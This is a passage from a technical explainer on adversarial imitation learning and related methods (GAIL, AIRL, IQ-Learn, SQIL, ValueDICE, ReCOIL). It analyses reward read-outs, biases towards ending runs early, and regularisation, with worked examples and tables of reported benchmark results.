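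Ho and Ermon prove more generally that any strictly decreasing convex classification loss corresponds to a penalty on the reward and a distance between behaviours. GAIL's logistic loss gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and an exponential loss would give the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√ρ_E − √ρ_π)².

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid with 376 sensor readings run. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on the true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The baselines included cloning and two other methods, one using Abbeel and Ng's reward class and the other using Syed and Schapire's. Those two methods used the same policy updates and amount of practice as GAIL. The table gives some of the average scores.

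| Task (expert's score) | Demonstrations | Cloning | Abbeel and Ng's rewards | Syed and Schapire's rewards | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4,463) | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 |
| Hopper (3,571) | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker (6,717) | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Walker | 25 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 |
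| Ant (4,228) | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid (9,575) | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |

GAIL nearly always came closest to the expert. The two feature-based methods did well on Hopper, but on Ant they scored below a policy that acted at random. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the baselines on the three classic control tasks, but on one of them, mountain car, the method with Abbeel and Ng's rewards scored slightly higher in three of the four settings.

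Cloning outperformed GAIL on Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 on average and GAIL scored −67, while the expert scored −4. Adding a small entropy bonus raised GAIL's average score to −32. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on the other eight tasks.

The gap between GAIL and cloning is less certain than it appears in the table. Cloning scored 5,947 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18, so its results depended heavily on chance or on details of training. Cloning also trained on only 70% of the pairs, because the rest were used to decide when to stop training. For the larger robots, each score seems to come from a single trained policy.

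GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. For most of the robots, training took 500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 25 million pairs per robot. Humanoid took 75 million. TRPO needed about as much interaction to train the experts from the true reward.

### What remains once the learner matches the expert

When the learner chooses A 80% of the time, D is ½ for both actions and both rewards are 0.69. Similarly, in larger problems, if ρ_π equals ρ_E, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every pair that the expert or the learner visits, so the reward for each of these pairs is log 2. A new learner trained on that reward would get the same return per step whatever it did within those pairs. For other pairs, the objective doesn't determine D, and the reward depends on how the network extrapolates. GAIL's reward is a correction for one particular learner,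 and it contains no information about the task once that learner matches the expert.

An entropy bonus changes this slightly. With a weight of 1, the two-action learner stops at about 61%, where a reward gap of 0.43 balances the bonus's pull towards 50%. The gap shrinks to zero as the weight approaches zero.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, keeps a reward by changing the form of the discriminator:

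D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

The algorithm knows π(a|s), because this is the learner's own policy, so it only has to train f. Rearranging gives log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s). For the best discriminator, the left-hand side is log(ρ_E/ρ_π), and therefore

f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a)).

When the learner matches the expert, the last term is zero. D is still ½ everywhere, but f has become log π_E(a|s). In the example, its values are (log 0.8, log 0.2), or (−0.22, −1.61). The gap between them is 1.39, the same as for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

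With only one state, f has these values even while the learner is at 50/50, because π cancels. With many states, f also contains the log of the expert's visit frequency for the state divided by the learner's, and this term disappears only as the two frequencies become equal.

AIRL trains the policy on f − log π, and the average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximises f plus entropy. A new learner trained on the finished f with the same entropy bonus would therefore again choose A 80% of the time. However, log π_E is a softer version of the copying reward. Fu and colleagues also give f a special structure so that the reward will transfer to new environments, a claim examined in the discussion of transfer.

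Later papers often use the name AIRL for any method with the reward log D − log(1 − D), even when the discriminator is an ordinary network. Ghasemipour and colleagues do this when they identify AIRL with the reverse KL divergence. Without the policy's probability in the discriminator, that reward falls to zero when the learner matches the expert.

### Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

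GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is one of several that can be computed from the same discriminator. The table compares five such rewards, written in terms of x = log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π) for the best discriminator. The last row comes from *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025).

| Read-out | Reward for A, B with a 50/50 learner | Reward once the learner matches | Possible values |
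|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used by GAIL | 0.96, 0.34 | 0.69 | Positive |
| log D | −0.49, −1.25 | −0.69 | Negative |
| log D − log(1 − D), used by AIRL | 0.47, −0.92 | 0 | Any |
| −x · exp(x), used by FAIRL | −0.75, 0.37 | 0 | At most 0.37 |
| ½ · σ(x) · (tanh(x) + 1), used by DAIL | 0.44, 0.04 | 0.25 | Between 0 and 1 |

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is best if every run has the same length, but it can when the learner's actions affect how long a run lasts.

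An all-positive reward can make it better never to finish a task. In a parking task that ends once the car is parked, with γ = 0.99, a learner that parks in ten steps exactly as the expert does collects 0.69 per step under GAIL's read-out, for a discounted total of 6.6. A learner that circles the car park forever with D = 0.1 collects only 0.11 per step, but its discounted total is 10.5.

An all-negative reward can instead favour ending the run early, as with IQ-Learn, where robots could gain by falling over. With log D as the reward, a perfect imitator receives −0.69 per step forever, a discounted total of −69, while a robot that falls at once with D = 0.01 receives −4.6.

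AIRL's read-out can be positive or negative, but its average over the learner's own samples is −KL(learner‖expert), which is never positive, so it also tends to favour ending the run early. Chirra and colleagues found that this read-out and log D both performed poorly on MinAtar, a set of small versions of Atari games, and suggest this bias towards ending early as the likely cause.

The bias may also have helped GAIL in the 2016 experiments on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, where a fall ends the run. It can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, because those runs don't end early.

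Discriminator-Actor-Critic (Kostrikov et al., 2019) removes the bias by making every run that ends, whether the expert's or the learner's, continue forever in an extra "absorbing" state. The discriminator learns a reward for that state as for any other. A learner that parks like the expert then keeps collecting 0.69 per step after parking, for a total of 69, compared with 10.5 for circling. If the expert never falls, D is close to 0 in the absorbing state after a fall. With D = 0.01, falling at once earns −4.6 per step forever, or −461 in total, which is much worse than −69 for walking well. LS-IQ treats falls similarly, but with a fixed reward of −2 instead of a learned one.

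A simpler remedy is to make all runs equally long. Chirra and colleagues gave every run of their MuJoCo robots 1,000 steps. In the MinAtar games, fixing the run length made performance significantly worse.

### When the forward-KL read-out points the wrong way

FAIRL's read-out has a different problem. As shown earlier, a policy update that holds this reward fixed moves a 50/50 learner away from the expert. In this example, even small errors near an exact match grow. A learner at 79/21 should choose A slightly more often, but its rewards are −0.01 for A and +0.05 for B, which push it towards B. A learner at 90/10 already chooses A too often, but it gets 0.10 for A and −1.39 for B, which pushes it towards always choosing A.

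FAIRL did well in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments but poorly in both benchmark suites that Chirra and colleagues used. Chirra and colleagues think it did poorly because the read-out falls steeply and without bound when the log ratio is positive. Their measurements suggest another cause. When they trained learners with GAIL and DAIL, many log ratios lay between −1 and 0. FAIRL's reward peaks at a log ratio of −1 and decreases as the ratio rises, so over that range it gives a lower reward to behaviour that looks more like the expert's.

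Chirra and colleagues may also have put FAIRL at a disadvantage by using the same settings for every read-out. Ghasemipour and colleagues searched reward scales of 64 to 256 for FAIRL and 2 to 16 for the reverse-KL version.

### Searching for a better read-out

In Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL), Chirra and colleagues looked for a read-out by experiment instead of deriving it from a divergence. They started with the table's first four read-outs, written as code. They repeatedly gave pairs of functions and their scores to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote new functions combining them. To score each candidate, they trained a policy with it on MinAtar's Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. They tried 200 candidates in three hours.

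On the game used for the search, the winning function reduced the distance by 20% and raised the normalised score by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the original four. Chirra and colleagues then tested it on two other MinAtar games and five MuJoCo robots, using ten demonstrations and 16 runs per setting. It clearly beat the other read-outs on the two games. On the robots, it had the highest average score, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. The robot runs had a fixed length, so the bias towards ending runs early may explain some of its larger advantage over AIRL's read-out on the games.

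The new function gives almost no reward for behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's. At a log ratio of −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour, GAIL's reward is still 18% of what it gives for a perfect match, while DAIL's is less than 1%. They argue that rewarding such poor behaviour makes GAIL's training noisier. In support of this, σ(x) and ½(tanh(x) + 1), the two functions that DAIL multiplies together, each did worse alone. Both also stay between 0 and 1, so bounding the reward can't fully explain DAIL's advantage.

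A second search on Space Invaders found functions with a very similar shape, and DAIL's function was also among the five best in a search on Breakout, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. However, the function doesn't correspond to any f-divergence, so the usual argument that training converges to a match with the expert doesn't apply. Like every reward function that depends only on D, it also gives the same reward everywhere once the learner matches the expert.

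### Keeping the discriminator from becoming too good

With real data, the discriminator can easily become too accurate. In the earlier steering example, where the two angles differ by 0.01 degrees, a flexible enough network can separate the expert's samples from the learner's perfectly. D and GAIL's reward are then both close to 0 on everything the learner does, so the reward doesn't indicate how to change the policy. If the reward is log D instead, it is very negative, and small errors in the network can change it a lot.

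Researchers therefore usually regularise the discriminator. Weight decay penalises large network weights, and an entropy bonus favours outputs near ½. A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes at sampled points, while spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input. All of these restrict the rewards the discriminator can represent, so they change the distance the learner minimises. With a strong gradient penalty, for example, GAIL no longer minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence exactly. The distance it minimises depends on how far apart the behaviours are, as the Wasserstein distance does.

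In 2021, Orsini and colleagues published a large comparison of design choices in adversarial imitation, including read-outs and regularisers. Chirra and colleagues took their regularisation settings from that study and tested GAIL and DAIL on three MinAtar games. In these average scores, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert:

| Discriminator regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
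| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

GAIL did best on average without any regulariser, but the effect of regularisation varied widely between games. The gradient penalty raised GAIL's score on Space Invaders from 0.61 to 0.81 and lowered it on Asterix from 1.18 to 0.52. The effect also depended on the read-out, since spectral normalisation made GAIL much worse but did not change DAIL's average. A regulariser that works for one read-out on one task may therefore fail with another read-out or on another task.

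### Flow-matching discriminators

Another approach is to change the discriminator. *FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds one from flow matching, a method for training models that generate data. Flow matching draws paths from random noise to real data points and trains a network to predict the velocity along them. Following the predicted velocities from fresh noise produces new data. The network's average error along paths from noise to a given state-action pair roughly measures how much that pair differs from the training data.

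Wan and colleagues train one network on both the expert's and the learner's pairs, with a label to say which is which. Let e_E be its error for a pair when the label says "expert", and e_π its error when the label says "learner". The discriminator is

D = exp(−e_E) / (exp(−e_E) + exp(−e_π)),

so AIRL's read-out is simply e_π − e_E. The reward is high when a pair fits the expert's data better than the learner's. The policy being trained is a separate, simple network, because generating each action by flow matching takes several steps, and computing policy gradients through all of them is slow and unstable.

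The method also penalises the learner for departing from the flow model's actions. *FM-IRL* applies this penalty in states that the flow model generates along with the actions, so it resembles cloning. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it in the states that the learner visits. This is closer to DAgger, but the corrections come from a trained model that may be wrong in states the expert never visited.

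The 2026 version also divides both errors by a temperature of 0.1. This makes the difference between them ten times larger, which pushes D towards 0 or 1, although Wan and colleagues say the scaling stops D from jumping to those values.

The 2026 version had the best final performance on five of six navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, with four runs per task. On the sixth, Ant-goal, it was about level with cloned flow-matching and diffusion policies. In a task where a hand rotates a block, the 2026 version's success rate stayed above 95% as the noise in starting positions and goals increased to 1.5 times its original level. GAIL's fell from about 91% to nearly 50% with a little extra noise.

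Wan and colleagues also varied the quality of the expert on the walking robot Walker2d. With an expert that scored 5,357, their method reached 4,287, about twice the score of either cloned policy. Their method did worse than the cloned diffusion policy when the expert scored only 265, reaching 99 compared with 247.

These results don't show how much the flow-matching reward contributes by itself. In Wan and colleagues' tests, removing the penalty on actions or making it too strong made the method worse. The full method also differs from GAIL in its read-out.

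### Learning from states alone

Adversarial imitation can also work when the recordings don't include actions. Generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), which Torabi, Warnell and Stone introduced in 2018, replaces D(s,a) with D(s,s′), so the discriminator compares transitions. The learner finds out by practice which actions produce transitions like the expert's.

This only works if different actions have different effects. In the two-action problem, A and B both lead back to the same state, so the expert's and learner's transitions are identical. D is ½ from the start, and the learner cannot learn that the expert prefers A. If each action led to its own state, the transitions would reveal the expert's 80/20 split.

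Comparing single states would lose even more information because, as Ghasemipour and colleagues warn, two different policies can visit the same states equally often. Two cars driving round the same loop in opposite directions can do this, and only the order of their positions tells them apart.

They also used state matching to specify behaviour without an expert. They drew target distributions by hand and trained policies to match them by minimising the reverse KL divergence. A moving point learned to trace complicated curves, and a simulated robot arm learned to draw a wave on an imaginary cylinder. To teach the arm to push an object to a goal, they drew lines from the arm to the object and clusters of points around the goal. The arm learned some pushing, but it performed far worse than an arm trained by reinforcement learning with the task's own reward.

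### Matching features without a discriminator

Successor feature matching, which Jain and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids training a discriminator by returning to feature-based rewards, w·f(s). An action's successor features are the expected discounted feature totals from taking that action and then following the policy, so its Q-value is the dot product of w and those totals. The weights w are the gap between the expert's and the learner's average features, f_E − f_π. This is the same direction as in Abbeel and Ng's method, where it gives the reward that best separates the expert from the current learner.

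If A and B each led to a separate state with its own feature, the weights would be (0.3, −0.3) for a 50/50 learner, (0.1, −0.1) for a 70/30 learner and zero for a learner that matches the expert. The weights shrink in proportion to the difference in behaviour, and the method has no classifier that can become too accurate. Because the features can describe states alone, the method doesn't need the expert's actions. However, the learner can ignore anything the features leave out.

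## Stored data as comparison, and methods without a discriminator

GAIL needs so much interaction with the environment partly because every round uses new samples from the current policy. Discriminator-Actor-Critic needs less because it reuses old samples, training the discriminator against a replay buffer, a store of what the learner has done so far. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, acknowledge that this works well in tests but point out that it no longer guarantees a match with the expert.

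In the two-action problem, suppose half the buffer comes from an early learner that chose A and B equally often. For the whole buffer to match the expert's 80%, the current learner would have to choose A 110% of the time. The reward therefore favours A whatever the current learner does, and without an entropy bonus the learner eventually always chooses A. The error shrinks only as newer samples replace the old ones.

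### The telescoping identity

A change of variables removes the learner's samples from the objective altogether. Take any function V of the state and any policy with occupancy ρ. The average of V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] under ρ is (1 − γ) times the expected value of

[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + …

Each term after V(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

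E_ρ[V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]] = (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)].

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the policy, so the left-hand side has the same value for the learner, the expert and any mixture of policies, as long as they all start from the same distribution in the same environment.

To use this, write the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[V(s′)], where V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the learner's actions. In each state, the learner's average reward plus entropy is then V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)], and the identity gives

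E_π[r] + H(π) = (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)] = E_μ[V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]],

where μ is any valid occupancy. The learner's side of the common objective has become an average over starting states, or over value differences in any suitable data.

Recorded data only roughly fit this description, because algorithms usually sample early and late steps equally often instead of discounting the late ones. Over a long run, the plain average of V(s) − γV(s′) is close to (1 − γ) times the average value of all the states in the run, so equal sampling in effect treats every recorded state as a starting state.

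### IQ-Learn: one function for the policy and the reward

Garg and colleagues put the identity into the common objective. For a given Q, the best policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), and V(s) becomes log Σ_a exp Q(s,a). The only unknown left is Q:

max over Q of E_E[φ(Q(s,a) − γ · E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)]

Here φ(r) is r minus the penalty on a single reward, so the penalty ½E_E[r²] gives φ(r) = r − ½r².

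In the two-action problem with γ = 0.9, suppose Q is 4.98 for A and 4.23 for B. The gap of 0.75 means the policy chooses A 68% of the time. V is log(exp 4.98 + exp 4.23), or 5.37, so the rewards are 4.98 − 0.9 · 5.37 = 0.15 for A and −0.60 for B. These Q-values are the solution for the 80/20 expert under this penalty. The learner stops at 68% rather than 80% because of the entropy term. With an entropy weight of 0.01, which Garg and colleagues used on several tasks, it would reach 79.8%.

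With a table of Q-values, this is a concave maximisation. Log Σ exp is convex, so V is convex in Q and the implied reward is concave in Q. Applying an increasing concave φ and subtracting V(s₀) both preserve concavity. For the squared penalty, φ increases only for rewards below 1, but the best reward for this penalty, 1 − ρ_π/ρ_E, never exceeds 1. As before, concavity isn't guaranteed in the weights of a neural network.

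The algorithm also needs the sum over actions. For a robot with continuous actions, IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network to approximate exp Q, so it still alternates between two networks. However, the policy network has a known target, and Garg and colleagues prove that updating the policy network lowers the objective for a fixed Q when φ is increasing.

The online version estimates the last term from value differences over an equal mixture of expert data and the learner's buffer. The offline version uses expert data alone, which simplifies the objective. E_E[r] − E_E[V(s) − γV(s′)] is just E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)], and Q(s,a) − V(s) is log π(a|s). With the squared penalty, offline IQ-Learn therefore maximises

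E_E[log π(a|s)] − ½E_E[(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²],

which is behavioural cloning plus a penalty on the implied reward. The penalty links the Q-values of consecutive expert states, but nothing in the formula refers to a state from which the expert never acted.

A small test compared cloning with online IQ-Learn, which also practises in the task. The task has 100 steps, and half of the runs randomly enter a state that the single demonstration never visited. The right action there leads back to the demonstrated path. Cloning scored 54 out of 100, while online IQ-Learn scored 100.

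In the main online tests, Garg and colleagues gave each method one demonstration:

| Simulated robot | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
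| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn came close to the expert on Pong, Space Invaders and Seaquest, beat it on Qbert, and reached about 70% of the expert's score on BeamRider. On Hopper, its learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. On Pong, IQ-Learn's correlation was only 0.67.

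These results date from 2021, and later work qualifies them. As described earlier, the version that worked on robots averaged its penalty over learner data as well as expert data, and it gave the end of an episode the wrong value. Al-Hafez and colleagues also found that different ways of estimating the learner's return can train different policies, even when the estimates agree in theory. Averaging the implied reward directly over the learner's samples gave poor results on Hopper, Walker and a humanoid called Atlas, all of which can fall and end the episode. The researchers suggest that value differences suffer less because they hold down the value of every state the learner visits.

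Adding a constant to the reward can matter here too. Garg and colleagues tried three formulas for the reverse KL on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and one did noticeably worse than the other two. All three give the same divergence, but the worst one makes every reward 1 lower than log(ρ_E/ρ_π), the usual reward for the reverse KL. The familiar bias towards stopping may be the reason, since a LunarLander episode can end early.

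### SQIL: fixed rewards of 1 and 0

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) is much simpler. It puts the demonstrations in the replay buffer with a reward of 1, adds the learner's own transitions with a reward of 0, and runs ordinary soft Q-learning on batches drawn half from each. The learner can benefit from the reward of 1 without ever reaching a demonstrated state, because the algorithm keeps replaying the demonstrations. States from which the learner can get back to demonstrated ones then acquire higher values.

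With r again standing for Q(s,a) − γ · E[V(s′)], SQIL minimises

E_E[(r − 1)²] + E_μ[r²],

where μ is the learner's buffer. The best reward for each pair is ρ_E/(ρ_E + μ), which is exactly what an ideal discriminator would output. Against a 50/50 learner, that is 0.62 for A and 0.29 for B. SQIL therefore gets the discriminator's answer by regression, without training a classifier.

Expanding the squares shows how SQIL relates to cloning. Apart from a constant, the loss is −2E_E[r] plus squared penalties on the rewards of both data sets, and the identity turns E_E[r] into E_E[log π(a|s)] + (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)]. SQIL is therefore cloning with a penalty on the implied reward, except that its loss also falls when the value of the starting states rises. Reddy and colleagues prove the same relation starting from cloning. They show that a regularised form of cloning has SQIL's gradient plus one term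 that pushes V(s₀) down, which IQ-Learn keeps.

In tests on four image-based games and three tasks with low-dimensional states, SQIL outperformed behavioural cloning and was competitive with GAIL. In the car-racing test, the learner started at right angles to the track, a position that never occurred in the demonstrations.

One objection to SQIL is that its reward becomes less useful as the learner improves, because the buffer fills with expert-like behaviour labelled 0. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations keeps the effective reward for copying the expert at ½ or above, and Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping training once the loss levels off. Garg and colleagues object that the reward for a state-action pair depends on which data set it came from, so the target keeps shifting and training can become unstable near the end. They found SQIL uncompetitive on the robot tasks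 with one demonstration, and IQ-Learn's normalised Atari scores were three to seven times as high as those of earlier methods such as SQIL.

The small range of the rewards also makes the entropy weight important. With a weight of 1 and a buffer containing only current behaviour, the two-action learner settles at 57%, compared with 61% for GAIL and 68% for IQ-Learn. Since all the rewards are positive, SQIL also shares GAIL's bias towards keeping a run going.

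### ValueDICE: the reverse KL without the learner's samples

Kostrikov and colleagues had applied a similar change of variables two years before IQ-Learn. Their algorithm, ValueDICE, minimises KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), starting from a formula for this divergence that is due to Donsker and Varadhan:

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = max over r of −log E_E[exp(−r)] − E_π[r]

The best r is log(ρ_E/ρ_π), plus any constant. ValueDICE then sets r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[Q(s′,a′)], where the learner's policy picks a′. There is no entropy term, so the learner's average reward telescopes to (1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀,a₀)], and the problem becomes

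min over π, max over Q of −log E_E[exp(−(Q(s,a) − γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]))] − (1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀,a₀)].

It needs only expert transitions and starting states, and has no separate reinforcement learning step because Q is already the learner's value function.

The objective takes the logarithm of an average, so estimates from small batches are biased. With a single sample per batch, the logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving E_E[r] − E_π[r], with no penalty on the reward. In the two-action problem with a 50/50 learner, the true gradient is zero at the correct rewards, 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B. Single-sample batches still push A's reward up and B's down, each at a rate of 0.3, so the rewards never settle. Larger batches reduce the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledged the problem but found that correcting for it had a negligible effect.

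Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, raise two further objections to ValueDICE. The first is that it mixes in samples from the replay buffer when demonstrations are few, which changes the problem it solves. The second is that its change of variables rests on an assumption that rarely holds in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) explains that the samples must come strictly from a stationary distribution. In its tests on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from four sources, ValueDICE's results depended on the source, and it sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

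Garg and colleagues add that the policy update is adversarial and may not converge. In their HalfCheetah run with one demonstration, ValueDICE began to overfit after about 100,000 updates. They also show that replacing −log E_E[exp(−r)] with 1 − E_E[exp(−r)] removes the bias from the outer average and leads to the same divergence. On LunarLander, the two forms performed about equally well, so the bias may matter less than the other problems.

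### Reweighting imperfect recordings

A robotics laboratory often has a few good demonstrations and a large store of mediocre ones, but no chance to let the robot practise further. The stored data can then serve as a fixed comparison μ.

Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Boularias, Kober and Peters introduced in 2011, did this before neural-network rewards were common. It looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest in KL to that of a baseline policy, among those whose average features match the expert's to within a tolerance. The solution is

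P(τ) ∝ P₀(τ) · exp(θ·f(τ)),

where P₀ is the baseline's distribution. If the stored trajectories came from the baseline, the algorithm can estimate the model's average features by giving each of them the weight exp(θ·f(τ)). If they came from another policy, the weight also includes the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. The transition probabilities cancel, so the method doesn't need a model of the environment. The tolerance acts as a penalty on the absolute size of the reward weights.

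Reweighting fails when a few trajectories take nearly all the weight. If the returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a thousand stored trajectories give about as much information as 18 drawn from the right distribution. With a standard deviation of 3, they give less information than a single such trajectory.

DemoDICE, by Kim and colleagues, and SMODICE, by Ma and colleagues, both from 2022, reweight individual steps instead. Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, place them in a common framework. For any μ that is positive wherever ρ_E is,

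KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π‖μ) − E_π[log(ρ_E/μ)].

Matching the expert is therefore the same as maximising a fixed reward, log(ρ_E/μ), with a KL penalty for departing from the stored data. A discriminator can learn this reward in a single round of training, because the expert and stored samples it trains on don't change.

The rest of the problem uses the flow conditions for valid occupancies given earlier. With a multiplier V(s) for each condition, the best occupancy is

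ρ(s,a) = μ(s,a) · exp(r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s)),

and V minimises (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)] + E_μ[exp(r + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s))]. Every average is now over stored data or starting states. The exponential says how much weight each recorded step should get, and the learner then clones the stored actions with those weights.

DemoDICE adds a second penalty, α · KL(ρ_π‖μ), which keeps the learner nearer to the stored data. If there is one state, the stored choices are split 50/50 and α = 1, the learner chooses A two thirds of the time, instead of 80% without the second penalty. SMODICE leaves this penalty out.

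### When expert and stored data barely overlap

The coverage assumption requires μ to be positive wherever ρ_E is positive. If the stored data never contain A, log(ρ_E/μ) is infinite for A, and no reweighting of the data can produce A.

Partial overlap also causes problems. If the expert drives on a motorway and nearly all the stored recordings are from a car park, a discriminator can separate the two sets of data almost perfectly. It then gives nearly every stored step a very low reward, so the rewards are of little use for identifying which steps lead towards the motorway. Sikchi and colleagues argue that such errors grow during the reinforcement learning that follows.

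Their method, ReCOIL, adds the stored data to both sides of the comparison. It matches

β · ρ_π + (1 − β) · μ to β · ρ_E + (1 − β) · μ,

where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The two mixtures are equal only when the learner matches the expert, however poor the stored data are. The identity again replaces the learner's expected reward with values at the starting states, so training needs only averages over samples and never estimates ρ_E/μ.

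With a squared penalty, the stored data's direct contributions to the two sides cancel, and the objective becomes

β · (E_E[r] − E_π[r]) − ¼E_mix[r²],

where E_mix is the average over the mixture of expert and stored data. This is the common objective without entropy, and it differs from IQ-Learn's mainly in where it penalises the reward. The best reward is

r = 2β · (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(β · ρ_E + (1 − β) · μ).

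If the stored data contain only B, the learner chooses A and B equally often, and β is ½, the reward is 0.75 for A and −0.5 for B. Both values are finite and have the right sign. The reward for B is also finite if the expert never takes B but the stored data include it, whereas IQ-Learn's expert-only penalty lets that reward fall without limit. The reward can still fall without limit for behaviour that appears in neither data set.

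ReCOIL handles unrecorded actions separately. A network's Q-value for an action not recorded in a similar state is a guess, and maximising over all actions would often pick guesses that are too high. ReCOIL therefore estimates the best value in each state from recorded actions only, then trains the policy by cloning recorded actions, with more weight on those with high Q-values.

Sikchi and colleagues tested it on simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of stored data sets. Each learner had one expert demonstration and a pool of unlabelled recordings. For the walking robots, the pool held a million steps from a random or half-trained ("medium") policy, plus 200 or 30 hidden expert demonstrations. These are some of the average scores over seven runs, where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a good one:

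| Stored data | Task | Cloning all data | SMODICE | ReCOIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random + 200 expert | Hopper | 5.6 | 101.6 | 108.2 | 111.3 |
| Random + 30 expert | Hopper | 3.0 | 60.1 | 97.9 | 111.3 |
| Random + 30 expert | HalfCheetah | 2.2 | 2.3 | 76.9 | 88.8 |
| Random + 30 expert | Walker2d | 0.7 | 107.2 | 83.2 | 106.9 |
| Medium + 200 expert | Walker2d | 72.8 | 2.6 | 108.5 | 106.9 |
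| Human + expert | Hand turning a pen | 90.8 | −2.2 | 103.7 | 106.4 |

With random data, offline IQ-Learn scored below 6 on three of the four walking robots and between 33 and 42 on the fourth, Ant. ReCOIL did best in most settings, though SMODICE matched it when the random data included 200 expert demonstrations.

The results only partly fit the argument about coverage. Every pool of stored data for the walking robots contained expert demonstrations, so those tests didn't include a case with no overlap. SMODICE's score on Walker2d also fell from 105.9 to 2.6 when medium data replaced random data, although the number of hidden expert demonstrations stayed at 200. Lack of coverage can't explain that drop. The medium policy may have been harder for the discriminator to tell from the expert. On the pen task with human recordings, cloning all the data scored 90.8, so much of ReCOIL's score there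 may come from the quality of the data.

Sikchi and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in a smaller experiment with five possible end states, using each method to infer how often a given policy would reach each state. ReCOIL's approach recovered the correct frequencies, while methods that used only expert data or relied on coverage did not.

*A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) extends the mixture to demonstrations without actions. Its algorithm, DILO, learns a value V(s,s′) for each move from one state to the next, which measures how the move affects the learner's long-run distance from the expert. DILO therefore needs neither a discriminator nor a model that guesses the expert's actions. It solves a single minimisation over V, whereas ReCOIL solves a max-min problem. The policy is then trained to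 clone the stored actions, with weights proportional to exp(τ · V(s,s′)), where τ controls how strongly the policy favours high-value moves. This lets DILO learn a task from a video of an expert, but only if the robot's own recordings contain the movements the task requires.

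## Ranked and failed behaviour as comparison

Nearly all the methods described so far try to match the expert, so a learner gains nothing by improving on the expert. Their comparison data usually aren't labelled by quality either. GAIL, for example, trains its discriminator to score the learner's samples low whether they are good or bad. If someone ranks two runs or marks one as a failure, the learned reward can favour behaviour better than any in the recordings.

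### The Bradley–Terry model

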